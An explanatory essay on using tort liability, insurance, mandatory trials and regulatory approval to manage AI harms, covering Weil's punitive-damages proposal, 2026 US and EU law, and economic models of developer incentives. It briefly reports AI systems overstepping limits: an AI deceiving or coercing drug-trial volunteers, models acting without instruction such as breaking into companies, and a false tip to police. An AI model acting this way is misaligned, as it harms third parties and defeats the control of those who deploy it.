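After a large enough AI disaster, there may be no company left to sue, and perhaps no court to hear the case. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes making companies pay for such risks before a disaster happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk too large to insure, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the disaster that could have happened. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't find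 enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. The harm to them is limited, but the same behaviour in a more capable system could be catastrophic.

Suppose a flaw creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The developer could never pay $10 trillion. But if the flaw is also likely to cause ten small accidents of $1 million each, a court could add $100 million in punitive damages to each one. The developer would then expect to pay the $1 billion, which a large company can afford, and would have a reason to fix the flaw. Weil also recommends strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care, and insurance requirements that grow with a system's dangerous capabilities.

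The proposal works only if small accidents come before the large one and have the same cause. A court would need to estimate the 1 in 10,000, the same estimate that makes a tax on rare disasters so hard to set. Developers would also have much more to gain from hiding small accidents.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the victim's loss or more would be acceptable, and the award in the example is 100 times the loss. The Court also held in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Weil's damages would reflect a risk to such people, although a court might treat charging for a risk differently from punishing a past harm.

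### The law in late 2026

The Trump administration has turned to liability instead of new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new regulation. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by its models, the administration's AI task force warned developers to disclose such incidents immediately and remedy all the harm.

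Existing law may not support this approach. Legal experts told Eastland that cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak to deal with AI agents. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the business or person who deploys the model.

Congress has considered filling some of these gaps. Several senators from both parties want to impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced AI for its misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

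The draft is unusual because it concerns outsiders specifically. It would plainly apply when a model breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack. But it might not apply to sexualised images that a user requested, since the model did what its user intended. Covering such images would require liability for misuse, as the senators propose.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they weren't negligent. Any individual who suffers the harm can claim, whether or not they bought the product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. Both powers help because outsiders can rarely inspect an AI system.

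The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data, but not property or data used only for work. A pedestrian injured by a defective robot can therefore claim compensation. Purely financial losses aren't covered, so someone who loses their savings to an AI-written scam can't claim, and neither can a company whose systems are damaged by an AI agent. Privacy violations and discrimination alone aren't grounds for a claim. A product that works as intended may not count as defective, even if it hurts people.

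| Law or proposal | Does it protect customers? | Does it protect outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| American manufacturers' liability | Yes, against defects | Mainly when the product malfunctions |
| Senators' proposal (not law) | Possibly, if misuse harms them | Yes, against misuse |
| SAFE AI Act draft (not law) | Not through its third-party liability rule | Yes, against unintended actions |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Individuals, against defects | Individuals, against defects |

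A victim with a good claim is compensated only if someone can pay. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from companies' policies. If a small business uses an AI agent that harms a stranger, such an exclusion could leave the business to pay the damages itself. The business may then go bankrupt, and the stranger may get nothing.

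An insurance exclusion could also do some good, because a business that has to pay for its AI agent's mistakes may choose a safer agent or not use one. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats this caution as a problem and proposes four policies to build an insurance market that would speed up adoption. Faster adoption is better for outsiders only if insurers also check how safe the products are.

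### Can lawsuits replace regulation?

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Hawley argued that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, while lawsuits would let anyone harmed bring evidence to court. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) also proposes liability as the main way to regulate AI, in contrast to the European Union's approach of sorting AI systems by risk and setting rules in advance. The paper proposes dividing liability between developers and deployers according to where the harm comes from.

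The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also testified at the hearing, replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing laws have gaps. He returned to the subject in September 2026, after Sacks promoted an interview in which the investor Joe Lonsdale called for liability and attacked regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but denies that this is an argument against regulation. Aviation has both liability and regulation, and he thinks it needs both to be safe.

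Marcus quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who observes that cars, planes, drugs and financial services all have government standards, checks, incident reporting and liability. Marcus also quotes the entrepreneur Mark Cuban, who notes that relying on liability still means passing new laws for AI or working out how to apply old ones. By then Hawley supported regulation as well as liability, according to Marcus.

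There is a good case for liability where harms are common and moderate in size. A regulator that writes rules in advance has to guess what will go wrong, whereas a developer that expects to pay for harm will look for problems the regulator never thought of. But liability works only if victims can identify the developer, the developer can pay, and money can make up for the harm. Victims of a scam email often can't tell whose AI wrote it, the damages from a large disaster can exceed what the company is worth, and money can't make up for a death.

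Some rules also make liability work better. A legal duty to report incidents, for example, would help victims sue. The Philadelphia police could not have made a claim over Claude's false tip until Anthropic told them about it. The administration's own demand for immediate disclosure suggests it doesn't expect lawsuits to be enough either.

### Testing for harm to other people

Economists have tried to answer formally whether a government needs both tests and liability. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that chooses how novel to make an AI algorithm. More novelty makes the algorithm more useful but its effects on other people less certain. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone at once, or try it on a small group first and then decide whether to release it to everyone. The trial reveals how much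 harm the algorithm does.

The developer suffers from that harm like everyone else, but it ignores the harm to the N households in the population. If u measures the algorithm's benefit and h the harm to each person, on the same scale, the developer will release it when

h ≤ u

but society as a whole gains only when

h ≤ u/(N + 1)

With 99 households and a benefit of 100, the algorithm is worth releasing only if h is 1 or less, but the developer will release it for any h up to 100.

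Requiring a trial and official approval would stop the harmful releases, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that this wouldn't be enough. The developer still wouldn't pay for the harm done by algorithms that pass, so it would design riskier algorithms than is best for society. Making the developer liable for all the harm would solve the whole problem if it could always pay.

The result changes if the developer can't pay more than it earns from the algorithm. Suppose a product would earn $100 million, which is also its total value to users. It has a 10% chance of doing $2 billion of harm to others, and a $5 million trial would reveal whether it would cause that harm.

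| Choice | Developer's expected profit | Expected gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a trial | $90 million | −$100 million |
| Run the trial, and release only if harmless | $85 million | $85 million |

If the developer skips the trial and the product turns out to be harmful, it loses the $100 million it earned, and the victims bear the other $1.9 billion. A trial would only prevent a sale that leaves the developer with nothing anyway, so it isn't worth the $5 million it costs. But once the developer has run a trial and knows the product is harmful, it has no reason to go ahead, because even limited liability would take all its earnings.

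Guerreiro and colleagues recommend combining mandatory trials with liability. This combination doesn't require developers to get official approval before releasing a product, and in their model it comes close to the best possible outcome when trials are cheap. It falls slightly short because trials needlessly delay products that are safe enough to release immediately.

The 2026 version reaches a different conclusion because it allows developers to be more optimistic about the risk than the rest of society. If the developer in the example thinks the chance of harm is 0.1% instead of 10%, it expects to pay only $2 million in damages for an immediate release, even under unlimited liability. It expects a profit of $98 million without a trial and about $95 million with one, so it skips the trial. By society's estimate, the release still does $100 million more harm than good. Taxes set in advance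 could correct for this only if the regulator knew what each developer believed, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues now favour having the regulator decide whether a product needs a trial and, after the trial, whether to allow a full release. In their model, this works whatever developers believe, and even if developers can't pay for the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues compare it to the "sandboxes" in which more than 50 financial regulators let firms try new products on a limited number of customers, and cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as a similar step by a developer.

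The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because the developer in the main 2026 model doesn't choose how novel to make the algorithm. That choice was why approval alone failed in the earlier version. Approval can stop an optimistic developer from releasing a dangerous product, while liability gives the developer a reason to design a safer one. The 2026 version also measures every outcome using society's beliefs. If the developer is right about the risk and the regulator is wrong, approval will block useful products.

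Both versions depend on trials that measure harm to people other than a product's users. Companies already run trials, but to find out whether their products work for users. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that regulators would need considerable expertise and computing power to run trials of harm to everyone else. For example, if an AI agent sends hundreds of complaints to small companies on its users' behalf, a survey of those users might find that they are delighted with it, so the regulator would have to ask the companies about the harm.
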